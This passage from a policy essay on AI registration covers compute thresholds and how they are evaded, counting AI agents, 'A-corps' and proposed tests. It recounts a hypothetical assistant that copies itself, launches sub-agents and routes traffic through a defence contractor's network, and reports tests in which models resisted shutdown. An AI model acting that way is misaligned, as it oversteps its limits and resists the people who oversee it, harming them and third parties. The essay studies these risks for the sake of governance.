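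A milligram of toxin will be as deadly in ten years as it is today, but developers get more ability out of the same compute every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds annually, a model at New York's threshold of 10^26 operations this year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. In the third year it would take 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too. If officials lowered the threshold to keep up, it would soon cover universities and start-ups.

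Developers can also get around a fixed line. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, passes on four techniques that other researchers have identified:

- fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further
- reusing parts or outputs of existing models, for example by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one
- expanding a smaller model into a bigger one
- spending more compute when the model answers, for example by letting it reason longer or make many attempts

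Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could therefore take an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and make it much better at breaking into computers, bringing the total to about 5.05 × 10^25, roughly half the American threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, so that rule would not cover most fine-tuners either.

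The fourth technique is even harder to regulate because it needs no extra training. In Ansari's example, giving a model a certain capability takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it works longer on each answer. The thresholds Ansari examined exclude the computation used to answer.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are safe. Cheaper training undermines the second condition, and spreading training over many small sites would undermine the first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends registering large clusters as well as regulating models, with limits on speed and memory. A cluster is the AI unit most like a plague laboratory, since it has an address and an owner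 who can't copy it. But a register of clusters wouldn't show how anyone uses a finished model.

Revenue thresholds instead measure whether a company can afford to comply. New York lists only companies that pass both its revenue and compute thresholds, which leaves out a company without sales and also one with $50 billion in sales whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. A company can also fall off the list after one bad year, even though its models are as dangerous as before. The Select Agent Program, by contrast, requires a small college with one vial of plague to register just as a drug company must.

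### When one AI agent becomes eighteen

The line is hard to draw for models, but people mostly agree on what a model is. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, begins with a case in which people couldn't agree on what one AI agent is. A household in 2030 lets its AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open models to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household's connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. The cheap models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the AI agent that approved the route.

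One could reasonably count one AI agent in this story, or eighteen, or a few dozen. Arbel and colleagues give several reasons why simple counting fails. AI agents work in swarms and cooperate with models from other companies. A developer may replace the model, instructions and memory of a long-running AI agent until nothing of the original remains. Someone can also copy only the model or the whole conversation, which makes it unclear which copy is the original. An outsider grouping AI agents by their goals would have to guess those goals from behaviour, since nobody can reliably read them from the model itself.

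The three scholars separate two purposes of counting. "Thin" identity ties an AI agent's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by their goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They think thick identity is necessary because owners can't foresee everything their agents will do, just as a shop can't prevent every crime by its staff. Penalties also work only if they affect something the wrongdoer cares about. If one of two identical twins always takes the blame, the other has no reason to behave. In tests by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that no other copy existed, so some models may treat their copies as themselves.

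#### A company that holds the keys

Arbel and colleagues propose registering a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AI agents, instead of counting the agents themselves. A public registry would record its owners and its public keys. The AI agent in charge would hold the private key and could issue narrower permissions, for instance letting one copy read network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the permission without needing to know how many AI agents were involved. Anything signed with the company's key would legally be the company's own act, even if a sub-agent had misbehaved. The FBI could then follow the signatures from the contractor's network back to the company and its owner, provided the AI agents had signed their actions.

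They expect thick identity to follow without anyone having to define it. An AI agent in charge of a company's money has good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because a careless choice could empty the account. Companies that choose badly would go broke, and those that survived would behave like single actors with steady aims.

The thin half is convincing because it uses the same kind of certificates that protect websites, and one issuer of those already answers more than four billion checks a day. The thick half is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet. Hadfield and colleagues' worry about AI-run companies with no money applies here too, because an owner would usually lose only what the company holds. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage throwaway companies, but that depends on the amounts. At $50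 a company, a fraudster could afford a new one for every $9,000 refund.

### A hundred million entries a day

Suppose a developer has a million users who each set five tasks a day, and each task takes 20 sub-agents (AI agents that another AI agent starts to do part of its work). That makes 100 million instances a day, or 105 million counting the agents that start them. By comparison, the Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024.

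Computers could easily store 100 million short records a day, but people couldn't check them. At one minute each, checking one day's records would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 people. Most entries would describe something that had stopped running before a clerk opened the file.

The table applies five possible units to the same developer. The number of deployers is a guess.

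| Unit | Entries | Rate of change | What an entry can answer | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A few | Every few months, or with each update | What it can do and which tests it has been through | Who was using it |
| Developer | 1 | Seldom | Who trained it and who can search the logs | Which customer set the task |
| Deployer | Perhaps 2,000 | Weekly, as businesses start, close or switch models | Who offered the AI agent and can switch it off | Who asked for the action |
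| Principal | 1 million | Daily, as users come and go | Whom to ask or sue | What the AI agent did |
| Single instance | 100 million a day | Every second | Which run did it | Who is responsible, unless the entry names a principal |

The units near the top of the table are easy to register and help with questions about danger. Hugging Face needed to find one developer, and separate entries for the roughly 700 AI agents that attacked it would have been useless without that developer's name. The owner of the camera shop needed to identify a principal. When an AI agent is flooding a forum with requests, the most useful entry is the deployer's, because the deployer can stop the agent the same day.

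Single instances of an AI agent belong in a log rather than a register. American officials already handle plague this way, registering the organisation and leaving it to keep its own inventory of vials. An AI regulator could similarly register developers, and perhaps also the principals whose AI agents spend money, while requiring deployers to keep records of each run. One way to register principals would be through an A-corp, which would let a family or business put all its AI agents under one entry.

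### Testing the units and the line

Researchers could use past incidents to test which unit investigators need. They could collect 200 cases in which an AI agent harmed somebody and the responsible party is now known. They would give five teams the same evidence the victim had, and give each team a mock register built on a different unit. They would then record how long each team took to name the responsible party and how often it was wrong. If the team with the developer register solved most of the break-ins and the team with the principal register solved most of the frauds, lawmakers would have a good reason to keep both. The most important comparison would be with a sixth team that had only payment records and web addresses. If it did as well as the team with the register of a million principals, that register wouldn't be worth building.

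The compute threshold needs a different check, repeated every year. Evaluators could give the same tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, to models trained just above the threshold and to models trained with a tenth as much compute. They should include fine-tuned and distilled models, and let each model work on its answers for as long as a determined user would. If the models below the threshold matched the previous year's registered ones, officials would have to lower the threshold or start registering models by their test results.
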